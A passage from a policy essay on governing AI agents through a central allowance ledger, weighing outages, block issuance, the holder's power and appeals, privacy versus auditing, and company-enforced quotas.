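If the ledger failed, everyone's agents would stop at once. Handing out the allowance in blocks, as a developer could do with its regional servers, would keep agents working through a short outage. It would also make control slower in an emergency, because companies could still use up their blocks after the central holder had stopped issuing more. Somebody would also have to decide in advance whether a hospital's agents should stop when their block ran out.

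A central holder would also have a lot of power. It could refuse a refill to slow down a competitor's business or punish a critic, and suspicions about the motive behind the June order show how little trust there might be. Splitting the jobs would help. One body could set the total, another could keep the account, and a court could hear appeals. However, appeals would protect better against lasting abuse than against a single unfair refusal, because a court may take months to decide and a company could lose an important sale in the hour its agents were blocked.

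Privacy is harder to protect. The holder needs only the size of each charge, and issuing allowance in blocks would hide the timing of individual actions. Even so, a sudden rise in a law firm's use might reveal that it was working on a large deal. Collecting less detail also makes it easier for companies to report false charges. The holder could check a small random sample of reports against the receiving services' records, which would expose some companies' activity but far less than a full log would.

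Companies could avoid a central ledger if an authority divided the total budget into fixed quotas and each company enforced its own. The authority would have no live record of anyone's actions, and an outage would affect only one company. But the authority would have to divide the budget again whenever a company joined, and any quota a company didn't use would still be wasted.

Both arrangements need a single total, and no government can set one for the whole world. Separate national limits on the same global resource would add up, just as rival developers' caps do.
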